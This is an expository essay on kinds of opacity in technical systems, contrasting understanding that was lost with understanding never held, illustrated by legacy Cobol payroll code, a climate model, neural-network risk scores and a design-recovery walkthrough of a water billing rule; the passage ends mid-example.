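# Lost understanding and never-held understanding in opaque technical systems

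## What it means to understand a technical system, and three ways of failing to

A technical system is opaque to someone who does not know the elements of it that matter for understanding it. Most opacity is harmless. Few drivers could explain a gearbox, but they do not need to, because mechanics can. Opacity becomes a problem when someone has to repair, change or vouch for a system and cannot find anyone who understands it well enough to help. Software engineers have long had this problem with old programs. Philosophers of science took it up in the 2000s over computer simulations, and AI researchers now face it with neural networks. People say "nobody understands how it works" about all of these, but they mean different things, and what can be done depends on which meaning applies.

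### Three examples

In 2013 the US Defense Department was still paying most of its forces through the Defense Joint Military Pay System, a program already some 20 years old when the department's finance agency took it over from the Air Force in the early 1990s. Reuters' *How the Pentagon's payroll quagmire traps America's soldiers* (2013) reported that it had seven million lines of Cobol, a programming language from 1959. Kevin McGraw, who had recently retired after spending most of a 30-year career maintaining the part that handles Navy pay, said the documents explaining what the program contained and how it worked had disappeared long before. Someone new to his job could have read all the code but might have had nobody left to explain it.

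Such a program is a legacy system, an old system still in use whose makers are mostly no longer available. Governments have many of them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) that US federal agencies typically spend about 80 percent of their combined annual IT budget of more than $100 billion on running and maintaining existing systems. In 2019, GAO identified the ten critical systems most in need of modernization. By February 2025, the agencies had finished modernizing three of them.

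HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, presents a different difficulty. It is a computer simulation in the narrow sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a program that steps through a mathematical model to approximate how the modelled system behaves over time. HadCM3 simulates the atmosphere and the ocean together. A run that covers 400 years in half-hour steps takes about seven million steps, each containing a great many calculations. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the example of a published HadCM3 result in which the average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists who obtain such a figure know the model's equations and starting conditions, but they have great difficulty explaining why the result is 0.44 and not, say, 0.32.

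*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses a bank's system for assessing loans as its running example. The system receives an applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a number, say 0.794, which the bank reads as high risk. Suppose the system is a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings a training program has adjusted to fit the records of earlier borrowers. Its developers can print out every setting and still be unable to say how the settings combine to give 0.794. Asking a retired colleague wouldn't help either, because nobody chose the settings.

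### What it does, how it does it, and why its makers built it so

Understanding a technical system can mean being able to answer three questions about it. The first is what the system does, or which outputs follow from which inputs. The second is how its parts produce that behavior, which includes what each part contributes and how the parts connect. The third is why its makers built it that way. The answer to this question is the design rationale, which consists of the makers' reasons, including the options they rejected.

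An incident with the payroll system shows that people can know what a system did and how it did it without knowing why it was designed that way. In 2003 General Peter Schoomaker came out of retirement to become the Army's chief of staff. The finance agency stopped his retirement cheques, as it should have, but a computer-generated letter then offered his wife condolences on his death. Everybody, including the general, could see what the system had done. It was also possible to find out how it had happened. Programmers had set the system to treat any retiree who came off the rolls as dead, and an Army official told Reuters that they had since corrected this. It is less clear why somebody wrote the rule. Perhaps it was because retirees usually leave the rolls when they die. But a programmer relying on that guess would not know whether, for instance, payments to widows depend on the same rule,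 in which case deleting it would do harm elsewhere.

The word "why" has another use in this literature. Zednik, who takes his questions from the neuroscientist David Marr, asks "why" to learn whether a system's behaviour matches some regularity in the world. He illustrates this with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The network sorted them correctly, but it did so by weather, because the friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. That discovery belongs with the *what* question, since it concerns which features of the world the output tracks, not anyone's reasons for designing the network as they did.

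Answering the *how* question takes more than a list of steps. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who knows the result of every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a certain variable exceeded 1 at one step, and that one step earlier it exceeded 0.8 while two other variables exceeded 0.1. But she may not see the earlier values as the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened had one of them been smaller. The elements that matter for understanding must therefore include the connections between steps.

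Beisbart turns this into a test, taken from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an outcome arose can work out how a change in the setup would change the outcome, and which change would have led to a different outcome. For the sea-level figure, that means saying how treating clouds differently would change the 0.44 metres, or what would have to differ for the model to give 0.32. By this test, understanding is a matter of degree, because a person may manage only some of these inferences.

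Climate scientists do rerun the model with changes, for example to its clouds. This is slow, since one simulated month of a low-resolution version took about four hours on one processor in a measurement that Beisbart cites. Each run also produces another number that itself needs explaining. In 2007, Collins and colleagues varied the model's parameters in this way and concluded that the next stage of their work was to understand why ocean heat uptake and global temperature had changed so little. They had learned a good deal more from the reruns about what the model does, but still had much to learn about how it does it.

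### Whose understanding, and when

A system is understood by a particular person at a particular time, and *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to both. Understanding also depends on the question. In Zednik's example of a bank, the same system can be clear to a teller and opaque to a regulator at the same time. The teller, who types in applications, has to know the format for a date of birth, and a back-office employee has to know that 0.794 is a high score. The regulator wants to find out whether the system marks down people born abroad. If it does, the engineer who has to fix it needs to know which variables inside the system produce the effect.

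Writers who call a system opaque without saying to whom usually mean that it is opaque to a competent specialist. Beisbart specifies an average scientist who knows the model and the details of the program and has just run the program for the first time.

"Nobody understands it" can therefore mean three things. It can mean that nobody in the organization understands the system, in which case it may be enough to call someone who has left. Reuters could still reach McGraw after he retired, so whatever he knew about the Navy's code was not yet lost, even though he was no longer in the office. It can also mean that nobody understands the system anymore, because everyone who did has died or forgotten, or that nobody ever understood it.

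A group can understand a system even if no one member understands all of it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points out that software development has never required any individual to understand a whole system, but the team's members must understand enough between them to change it safely. Large simulations also depend on experts from several fields working together. Beisbart, citing the philosopher Cyrille Imbert, notes that expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole simulation.

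Understanding that is spread out like this can fail to cover how the parts fit together. Storey, who teaches at the University of Victoria, describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course that was building a software product quickly. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them further, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's account of one team. She describes their shared understanding as having fragmented, but it is hard to tell from outside whether any student had ever understood how the parts fitted together. There is less doubt about whether anyone once understood a system that a training program produced.

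### Code that people write, and weights that they do not

In ordinary programming, a person writes source code, which is text in a programming language such as Cobol that tells a computer what to do. Other people can read it. Its author had something in mind when writing each line, even if that thinking was confused.

A neural network is a formula, usually a very large one, that repeats one simple operation many times. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and, in most designs, applies a simple fixed function to the sum before passing the result to other units. The *architecture* specifies how many units there are, how they are arranged in layers, and how they are connected. The weights determine what a network with a given architecture computes.

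Nobody types the weights in. People write a *training* program and supply it with examples. Take a single unit with two inputs, an applicant's income (0.4 on some scale) and existing debt (0.7), and suppose that its weights start at −0.5 and 0.9. Its output is

(−0.5 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.43.

Suppose this borrower went on to default, so that the right answer was 1. The training program measures the error, commonly as the square of the difference between output and right answer, and works out how a small change in each weight would affect it. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

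new weight = old weight − 0.1 × 2 × (output − right answer) × input.

(The 0.1 is a step size the developers pick.) The weights become roughly −0.45 and 0.98, and for the same borrower the unit would now give 0.50, which is closer to 1. The program then goes on to the next example. Large networks have billions of weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly.

The person who wrote that update rule can explain it completely, but nobody chose the value 0.98. Zednik makes the same distinction, noting that developers decide on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not on the final values of the weights. Developers can look up those values at any time, so the opacity does not come from a lack of access. Looking them up is of limited help, partly because the weights interact in complicated ways, and partly because the things most useful for explaining a network's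 behaviour often do not correspond to individual weights.

Developers can say why they preferred one architecture to another, but not why they preferred a weight of 0.98 to 0.97, because nobody made that choice. They can only describe how training produced the value, from particular examples in a particular order under a particular rule.

### Lost and never held

*Lost understanding* is understanding that at least one person once had and that nobody available now has. *Never-held understanding* is understanding that no one has ever had, even though the system works. Both terms are safest when applied to one part of a system and one question about it. The reason for a particular payroll rule is probably lost if the programmer who wrote it has gone, since that programmer presumably had a reason. It is less certain that an understanding of how all seven million lines work together has been lost,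 because perhaps no one person ever had it. The developers of the bank's network can still explain its architecture, but no one has ever been able to explain how its weights turn an address into a risk score.

Nobody has ever followed every step of a long run of the climate simulation, so that understanding is also never-held. But people wrote the rules that govern each step, and they know what each rule represents in the atmosphere or the ocean. They can't follow the whole run mainly because there are so many steps and the effects accumulate. A single step in the network is even simpler (multiply, add), but knowing it tells a person almost nothing about what the whole computation does. Humphreys calls a process essentially epistemically opaque when a given kind of knower, because of its nature, cannot know all of the process's relevant elements.

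Anyone faced with an opaque system needs to find out early whether there is any lost understanding to recover. With old payroll code there usually is. In April 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it had replaced a Cobol payroll system despite limited documentation. Working with two other agencies over eight months, its staff analysed the rules in the old code, mapped which systems depended on which, and tested the replacement from end to end. This is the department's own account, and it covers the *what* and the *how* but doesn't mention the original programmers' reasons. Reasons are harder to recover. Storey considers it difficult and sometimes impossible to recover intent that nobody recorded when the decisions were made, though that intent did once exist. Nobody has ever had an explanation for the weights of the bank's network, so no archive or retired employee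 can supply one, and somebody has to work it out for the first time.

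## How to tell which kind of opacity a system has

Two separate questions help identify the kind of opacity a system has. The first is whether anyone ever understood the system, which determines whether understanding was lost or never held. The second is whether anyone could understand it. If no one could, the system is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Answering one question usually does not answer the other, so the kinds of opacity do not lie on one scale from mild to severe.

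### What people knew and what people could know

Examining a system reveals little of its history. A copy of the military payroll program from 1995 could be identical to a copy today, but in 1995 there were probably people who could explain lines that nobody can explain now. Facchini and Termine report that most researchers who try to make AI systems understandable implicitly treat opacity as an intrinsic property of a machine-learning system that results from its complexity. Someone who takes this view will examine the system closely but may never ask who used to work on it.

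If a person once knew something, then a person can know it, so a lost element is not by itself essentially opaque to people. It may still be unrecoverable, for example because a programmer died without telling anyone her reasons, but then the obstacle is missing evidence and not a limit of the human mind. Humphreys's condition, however, concerns *all* of a process's relevant elements together. Each of the payroll program's seven million lines may have had a programmer who understood it, while the whole was too much for any one person. In that case, the program as a whole would be essentially opaque, although each line would only be a case of lost understanding.

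Philosophers dispute what Humphreys means by calling such knowledge "impossible". Zednik takes it to mean impossible in practice, given the knower's time, money and computing power. On that reading, Kevin McGraw could learn things about the Navy's pay code over most of a 30-year career that would be impossible for a successor to learn in two months. Better techniques of analysis would also make fewer things impossible to know.

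The fact that nobody has understood a system so far is only weak evidence that nobody can. Showing that nobody can requires an argument about limits. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes a case where something nobody had understood turned out to be easy to see. Google researchers wanted to know what a neural network that recognised objects in photographs picked out when it labelled a picture "dumbbell". They started with an image of random noise, made two randomly changed versions of it, kept whichever one the network scored as more like a dumbbell, and repeated this many times. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had never included a dumbbell without an arm.

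Anyone can see that answer in the pictures. Creel thinks the engineers would probably not have found it just by watching the network identify dumbbells correctly. Even with the pictures, it would have been hard to tell which group of neurons to alter, so researchers with this kind of problem typically retrain the network on better examples.

| Did anyone ever know? | Could a person know? | Example |
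|---|---|---|
| Yes, but nobody available now does | Yes | Why the payroll program treated every retiree who left the rolls as dead, if the programmer has gone |
| Yes, but nobody available now does | No | None, for people with the same abilities and resources |
| No | Yes, and it proved easy | That a network recognised dumbbells partly by the arms holding them |
| No | No, without help from a machine | Every calculation in a 400-year run of the HadCM3 climate model |
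| No | Nobody can say yet | How all the weights of a large network together produce one answer |

Before the Google researchers investigated their dumbbell puzzle, it would have been hard to tell apart from the unexplained weights of any large network. Researchers can find out whether never-held understanding is attainable by trying to get it, but a failed attempt shows only that the methods used so far don't work.

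### Five questions, in order

The following questions are usually enough to tell which kind of opacity an element has. Those that are easy to answer come early, as do those that depend on people who may not be around much longer.

*Which element is opaque?* It may be the code, the numbers set by training or calibration, the design rationale, or the manufacturing process, as with Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that its US makers had to relearn how to produce. It can also be something about one particular run. Creel gives the example of balloon-borne telescopes that measure radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays hit the electronics and flip individual bits, which corrupts the data. Studying the software would not reveal the fault, because the software is fine. The next step is to list the opaque elements separately and take each one through the remaining questions,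 because a single verdict on the whole system will be wrong about some of its parts.

A design document that gives reasons is some evidence that someone could once explain the system, and so is a test written for the exact odd case that a rule handles. A record of someone correctly predicting what a change would do is better evidence, because people can write down reasons that they made up afterwards.

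The fact that people wrote a system doesn't show that anyone ever understood it. Programmers who add a new component to a climate model often have to patch the code until everything runs together again. Creel, following the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, calls such a patch a kludge when it makes the model work but has no principled reason behind it. The programmer presumably knew which fault the kludge fixed, but nobody can say that it represents clouds, for example, any better, because it was never meant to represent anything. After years of such patches, the model may work for reasons that none of its programmers ever knew. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) quotes Winsberg as saying that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features account for their models' successes and failures.

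Machine authorship also does not prove that understanding was never held. If the Google researchers had told nobody about the arms and then left the company, their successors would have faced a case of lost understanding, even though a training program had set every weight.

If someone once had an account of how the system works, the next step is to find out what happened to it. If no one did, there is no need to search the archives. If it's unclear whether anyone did, it's worth making a few phone calls first.

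*Do people or records survive?* People are the first source to try, because they can answer follow-up questions and say what they would have expected from a change. Records may be out of date, so an investigator has to check them against the current system. If neither survives, the code is still evidence of what the system does and how, but the reasons for its design usually can't be recovered. The staff who replaced the health department's payroll system got its rules from the code.

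If a person can understand each step of a system, it may be opaque only because it has too many steps to check. Some computer-aided proofs, for example, split a theorem into thousands of cases and prove each one. A mathematician could print out the cases and check any of them, but Creel points out that checking a long enough computation line by line could take more than a lifetime. She argues that the computer's speed is not the difficulty, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, and people can simply read the log afterwards.

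The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whom Creel discusses, offers a usable test. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. How much time is reasonable depends on who needs the answer. A mathematician may be able to wait years, but a bank clerk with a blocked payment can't wait until next week. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, includes this in his definition of "Humphreys opacity", which a process has when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps of the process in a timely manner.

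Creel objects that working through one calculation from start to finish does not make the whole model clear. The traced path might be one that leads straight to an error message. Even someone who knows every step may, like Beisbart's super-scientist, not see how the steps connect.

When the steps are meaningful, people can check a result they cannot follow. They can inspect a sample of the steps or have a second program do the same job. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages written in different programming languages. When they compared the results, they found previously unknown coding errors.

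One test is whether a designer supplied the system's parts or somebody has to discover them. Ordinary code is usually divided into functions, each with a name and a purpose. A reader who knows that a function multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) can go on to ask what the result is for. A neural network has units too, but they are simple and very numerous, and Creel concludes that a map of them would not be enough to explain how the network classifies anything.

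*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives an example from psychiatry that shows the difference within one kind of system. A psychiatrist may help developers choose what a program should measure in a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, or the developers can let the network construct its own measurements. The network moves a small filter over the image, computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each region, and passes the sums to the next stage. Any psychiatrist understands cortical thickness and can say whether it ought to matter, but somebody has to find out what the network's own measurements respond to before judging whether they should matter.

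If a designer supplied the system's parts, the analyst still has to trace how they interact. Otherwise, the analyst must first identify useful parts, and there may be several ways to divide the system.

### What the published classifications leave out

Philosophers and social scientists have classified opacity in several ways. Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification names three sources, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Burrell associates the third particularly with machine learning. Creel quotes her on the mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason.

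Burrell's classification gives some indication of who understands a system now. If a company keeps a program secret, someone inside the company may well understand it. Doboszewski and Elder cite COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect it because it is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. If the problem is technical illiteracy, someone with the right training can help. But a program whose only expert has died fits none of Burrell's three categories, since nobody is hiding anything, her successor may be an excellent programmer, and the program may be short.

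Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside, because she is interested in opacity that troubles people who are skilled and have full access. She distinguishes three things that such people may or may not know:

- the algorithm, meaning the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs (*functional transparency*)
- how the code carries out that algorithm (*structural transparency*)
- what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data (*run transparency*)

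In the payroll case, the first is the rule that a retiree who leaves the rolls counts as dead, the second is which lines of Cobol apply it, and the third is what happened to General Schoomaker's record in 2003. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others, so her scheme is useful for identifying which element is opaque. It does not cover design rationale, although she recognises, in discussing kludges, that some code has no principled reason behind it. She touches on history only briefly, attributing the structural opacity of large simulations to their size and gradual accretion, and does not ask whether anyone understood them when they were smaller.

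The third classification, Boge's from 2022, covers only neural networks, not old code or forgotten reasons. Doboszewski and Elder report that he separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it learned. For a bank's risk model, the "how" is the way training changed the weights, and the "what" might be that people at certain addresses default more often. The question of lost understanding does not arise for a newly trained network, because there has been no time for anyone's understanding of it to be lost.

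Other writers consider whether opacity can be removed at all. Grünke argues in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022) that opacity does not in principle prevent us from gaining knowledge from computer simulations, but that what he calls model-opacity might be fundamental in machine learning. The chapter on this, which he wrote with Boge, traces the opacity of simulations to their complexity and much of the opacity of neural networks to the learning method itself. Alvarado maintains in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) that some opacity does not come from any limitation of the person trying to understand the system, which would mean that a more capable person could not remove it.

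The classifications by Burrell, Creel and Boge have no category for understanding that somebody once had. Neither does the wider survey by Doboszewski and Elder, which adds further distinctions between kinds of opacity in machine learning. This is probably because these philosophers mostly write about science and machine learning, where the people who built the system are often still working on it. The omission is easy to repair, because Humphreys had already defined opacity relative to a person *at a time*. Users of the other schemes can keep them and ask, for each opaque element, whether it would have been opaque to someone else twenty years ago.

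### An old bank program that calls a fraud detector

Suppose a bank processes payments with a Cobol program from the 1980s. In 2021 the bank added a neural network that gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the old program now blocks any payment that scores above 0.85. A customer has paid her rent to the same landlord every week for almost two years. One Friday her payment scores 0.91, the program blocks it, and an investigator has to find out why.

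"The fraud system is a black box" would be a poor start, because the investigator is dealing with at least five different things.

| Opaque element | Did anyone ever know? | What stands in the way | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the limit is 0.85 | Yes, an analyst who has since changed jobs | Nobody has asked her | Email her |
| Why the old program exempts some landlords from the check, but not this one | Probably, but its author is dead and left no notes | Missing evidence | Read the code for the rule, and look for old procedures that might explain it |
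| Whether the night's run handled all three million payments correctly | No | The number of steps, each of which is clear | Check a sample, or recompute the totals with another program |
| How the weights turn this payment into 0.91 | No | The steps mean little, and nobody has identified the parts | Vary the inputs, then analyse the network if that is not enough |
| How the old program and the network affect each other | No | Nobody has looked | Print out the data that pass between them |

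The investigator varies the inputs and finds that the number of earlier payments to the same payee matters far more than the rest. The customer has made 100 payments to the landlord, but the network received a zero. The Cobol program stores this number in a two-digit field, so after 99 it goes back to 00. The network had learned from past frauds that paying a new payee is risky, and it scored the landlord as a new payee.

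The programmer who made the field two digits wide presumably knew its limit, which did no harm at the time. The network's developers knew what the input was supposed to mean. No one had known what would happen when the two were combined, since the programmer had left decades before the network arrived. Yet the fault takes only a minute to understand once the number is on the screen. Creel describes a similar error in scientific software, where a programmer calls a ready-made integration function that does not treat the data as she expects. The function returns a number without an error message, and tracing her own code may not reveal the mistake, because it lies in the mismatch between what she expected and what somebody else wrote.

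The investigator can now fix the field and release the payment without understanding the weights. If the customer had asked whether the network also gives people lower scores for living on certain streets, the investigator would have had to examine the network in much more depth.

### Two misdiagnoses and what they cost

Suppose the investigator had treated the weights like old code. She might have spent three weeks searching the project files from 2021 for the reason the network gives so much importance to earlier payments. The files would have shown who chose the architecture and the training data, but they could not have contained a reason for the weights, because nobody had one. She could also have mistaken something else for a reason. For example, she might have found a sales slide with the claim that the system "prioritises unfamiliar payees", and after a few months people at the bank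 would have been repeating it as the design rationale. A scientist who searches for the physics behind a kludge runs the same risk, since one can usually think of some physical justification after the fact.

The opposite mistake is to reverse-engineer what a retired colleague could have explained. Suppose the author of the exemption for landlords could still be reached. A team that did not think to ask might spend three months tracing the rule through the code and learn exactly which landlords it exempts, but not whether the bank had promised this to someone in a contract. The project files will usually still be there next year, and so will the weights if the bank keeps a copy, but the author may have forgotten the reason by then.

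A rough calculation shows how small the chance of an answer can be while still making it worthwhile to ask first. Let *a* be the cost of asking, *r* the cost of reverse-engineering, and *p* the chance that someone can be reached who knows the answer. Asking first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*r* on average, because the team has to do the reverse-engineering only if asking fails. That is less than *r* whenever

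*p* > *a*/*r*.

If tracing the rule takes 60 working days and finding and calling former staff takes half a day, calling first saves time on average when the chance of getting an answer is above 1 in 120. Searching an archive for 20 days saves time only if the chance is above 1 in 3. It therefore makes sense to call people even when success is unlikely, but to search archives only when there is some sign that they contain an answer. The chance that anyone understands the network's weights is close to zero unless somebody has already analysed them, and one email to the developers is enough to find out whether anyone has.

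## Recovering what the makers of a legacy system knew

When a program's original programmers leave, their successors usually still have the code and often have some documents. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that these are not enough, because the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and the code and documentation are secondary. If he is right, even complete documentation would not replace the knowledge lost when the programmers left.

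### Naur's program theory

Naur calls this knowledge the *theory* of the program, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, argue about it and answer questions about it. In Naur's example, a student who has the theory of Newton's mechanics can do more than recite that force equals mass times acceleration. She understands how the law applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and can recognise similar cases herself.

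According to Naur, the theory lets a programmer do three things. She can say which real-world activity each part of the code handles, and where the code handles any given activity. She can justify why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, she can find a good way to make it because she sees which existing feature the new demand resembles.

Naur thinks no set of rules could replace this sense of resemblance. He compares it to recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine, which people do without being able to state their criteria. Computers now recognise faces too, but they learned from examples, so Naur may still be right about rules. Still, it is less obvious now than in 1985 that only a person could have the theory of a program.

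His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler for one language. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of that language, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's work. A gave B the full annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

B then sent A its proposals for the extension. In several major cases, B had overlooked facilities already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. With their help, B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organization later took it over without any advice from A. About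 ten years after that, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible, but all kinds of additions had made it entirely ineffective.

This is one anecdote, and Naur doesn't name the compiler or the people. Group A was also judging changes to its own design, and nobody knows how B would have done with another six months to read. But B's members had documentation that contained the information they needed and did not see that it applied to their problem, so better record-keeping alone might not have helped.

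In Naur's other example, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production and adapted it to each customer's site. The company's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was being designed. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance from the company, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders could clear up easily.

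Naur suggests why it helps so much to have people around who understand the system. The theory in their heads has no fixed order or division into parts, and they can explain it as questions come up, whereas a document covers only the questions that its writer thought of.

### When a program dies

Naur considers a program alive as long as a team that has its theory remains in control of it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so people may notice its death only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Much of the military payroll system may have been dead in this sense while it was still paying soldiers.

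New programmers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have its theory. Naur compares this to learning a musical instrument, which requires supervised practice.

Naur uses the term *revival* for a new team rebuilding the theory of a dead program, and says that doing so merely from the documentation is "strictly impossible". But he also warns that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the code, which suggests that it is possible. The two statements are consistent if he means that a new team can't recover the original theory but can form its own, which may fit the code well or badly.

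Naur would rather discard the old code and let the new team solve the problem afresh. He expects this to cost no more than reviving the old program, and possibly less, but gives no figures. The advice makes sense for a compiler, since the language definition specifies what the program has to do. It is riskier for payroll or billing, where the old code may be the only remaining record of hundreds of decisions about particular groups of people. A team that discarded the code would probably learn about many of those decisions from complaints.

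### Whether writing can carry the theory

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims the opposite of Naur. It argues that AI systems that write software can't carry a program's theory because they start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the theory has to be stored elsewhere, mostly in the code. People can also inspect, run and verify whatever part of the theory is in the code, which they can't do with a programmer's memory.

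That is an advantage, especially once the programmer has died. But the argument shows only where the theory would have to be for such systems to use it, not that all of it can be there. For example, a line of code that blocks payments scoring above 0.85 does not contain the reason for choosing 0.85.

Programmers could, however, write the reason for a piece of code next to it. In literate programming, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced, a programmer writes an explanation for human readers and places the code inside it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents a new programming language in this tradition and argues that well-written natural language is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory.

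This seems right about design rationale. A successor who has the single sentence "We chose 0.85 because the fraud team could review only 200 payments a day" is much better off. Group B's mistakes were different, because the group had the explanation and failed to apply it. Prose is probably better at passing on reasons than the judgement to see when they matter. The reasons still have to be written down while somebody knows them.

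Good records can remain useful for decades. Teams at the now-closed Rocky Flats Plant made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. Jason Kritter heads the data division of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. In the laboratory's magazine (2026), he credits those documents with helping the laboratory make better decisions today. He also writes that some lessons can't be found in manuals or databases and have to pass from person to person.

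But the laboratory's readers are weapons specialists, so they already know much of what a manual leaves out. Naur expected this to be usual. He thought hardly anyone would assign a dead program to people who knew nothing of the original team's theory.

### Recovering a design, step by step

In software engineering, *design recovery* means working out how an existing program's parts fit together and what each is for, using the program itself and whatever else survives. The steps below start with whatever might disappear soonest.

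It helps to find the system's surviving authors, bring the code to the conversation, and ask about specific cases. "How does billing work?" tends to get a lecture, while "What would go wrong if I deleted this line?" draws on the ability that Naur thinks documents can't convey. People misremember, so the investigator should record who said what and when, and treat each answer as a claim to check. Users and clerks are also worth asking, because they may know why a rule exists even if they have never seen the code.

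Investigators should copy the system's records and change history early, before someone switches off an old server. The records include manuals, error reports, contracts, old test plans and letters from regulators. Many newer programs have a version-control system, which stores each change with its date, author and usually a short message. It also shows what else the author changed at the same time, which can be a better clue than the message. In older programs, the history may be a list of dates and initials at the top of a file.

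Investigators can record how a legacy program behaves now by writing *characterization tests*. They give the program many inputs and save its outputs, without asking whether the outputs are right. If someone later changes the program and an output differs from the saved one, they know the change affected that output. Old programs often contain errors that other programs rely on, so it is safer to preserve the errors too at first. The tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no settings has more than a billion combinations, and a rule that applies only on 29 February is easy to miss.

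**Tracing data and control flow.** Data flow is the path values take through a program, and control flow is the order in which its instructions run and the conditions that decide whether they run. To explain a wrong total, an investigator works backwards from it to every line that could have affected it, which usually leaves a small part of the program to read. Before changing a line, she traces forwards from it to find what depends on it. Software can do much of this tracing, though it may miss connections that run through files or other programs.

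The investigator proposes a purpose for each part of the system. "Subtracts 8 percent" describes what a line of code does, while "compensates customers for late bills" proposes what it is for. A useful proposal has consequences that the investigator can check. If the line compensates for late bills, it should have no effect on bills that were on time.

**The investigator should check the proposal against records and people who worked with the system.** The proposal came from the code, so agreement with the code is weak support for it. A contract or a remark from a former clerk is separate evidence. If nothing confirms the proposal, she should mark it as a guess in whatever she writes, or the next programmer will take it for a fact.

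The recovery work is finished when the team can predict what a proposed change will do and tests confirm the prediction. For most programs, the team needs this understanding only for the parts it intends to change.

### Why this can work

Design recovery works because people built the program out of parts with purposes and shared most of their conventions with the people who now read it. A programmer who finds a routine called CALC-TAX can guess what it does. She also knows that tax is usually calculated after discounts and that the amounts have to match the accounts, so she has some idea of what the routine should contain before she reads it, and she notices if it does something else.

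Programmers also solve common problems in similar ways. A loop that adds each item to a running total looks much the same in a 1975 program as in a recent one. A reader who recognises the loop can treat it as one unit, instead of following each addition and comparison, and go on to ask what the total is for.

The clues left in a legacy system can mislead. Programmers who need to store something new sometimes reuse an old field, so a field called FAX-NUMBER may contain an email address. A kludge may have no purpose beyond making a particular error go away. And if the original team never understood how two parts worked together, there is no understanding of their interaction to recover, even if each part is clear on its own.

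Different reasons can also lead to the same code, so when a new team finds a purpose that fits, it may not be the one the makers had. A plausible purpose is often enough to make a safe change, but not when the actual reason places an obligation on somebody.

### An unexplained discount in a billing program

Suppose a water company has a billing program from 1987 with a rule that nobody at the company can explain. In plain English, it reads:

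> If the customer is in region 7 and the bill covers more than 95 days, multiply the usage charge by 0.92.

The company normally bills every 90 days. The finance director wants to remove the discount, and a programmer has to find out whether that is safe.

She can tell from the code what the rule does and what depends on it. She traces the rule's inputs and finds that the region comes from a table of postal districts and the number of days comes from the last two meter readings. The program uses the reduced charge to calculate tax and also puts it into a monthly report for the regulator, so deleting the rule would change the report as well as the bills.

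Next she runs last year's 240,000 bills through the program twice, with and without the rule. The results differ for 310 bills, by a total of about $1,700. So the rule is still in use, but it costs the company little. She also tries a bill covering exactly 95 days, which gets no discount.

She now has an idea about the discount's purpose. The first 30 units of water on each bill cost $1.50 each, and any further units cost $2.00. If the company reads a meter late, the bill covers more days and the customer is more likely to pay the higher price. The discount might make up for this.

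To check, she takes a customer who used 40 units in 100 days. The charge before the discount is

(30 × $1.50) + (10 × $2.00) = $65.00.

If the company had extended the cheaper allowance in proportion to the longer period, the customer would have had 30 × 100/90, or about 33.3 units, at the lower price, and the charge would have been about $63.33. Fair compensation would be $1.67, but the program takes off $5.20. A customer who used only 20 units never reached the higher price and lost nothing, yet still gets $2.40 off. Even if somebody chose 8 percent as a generous round figure, that wouldn't explain why only region 7 benefits.

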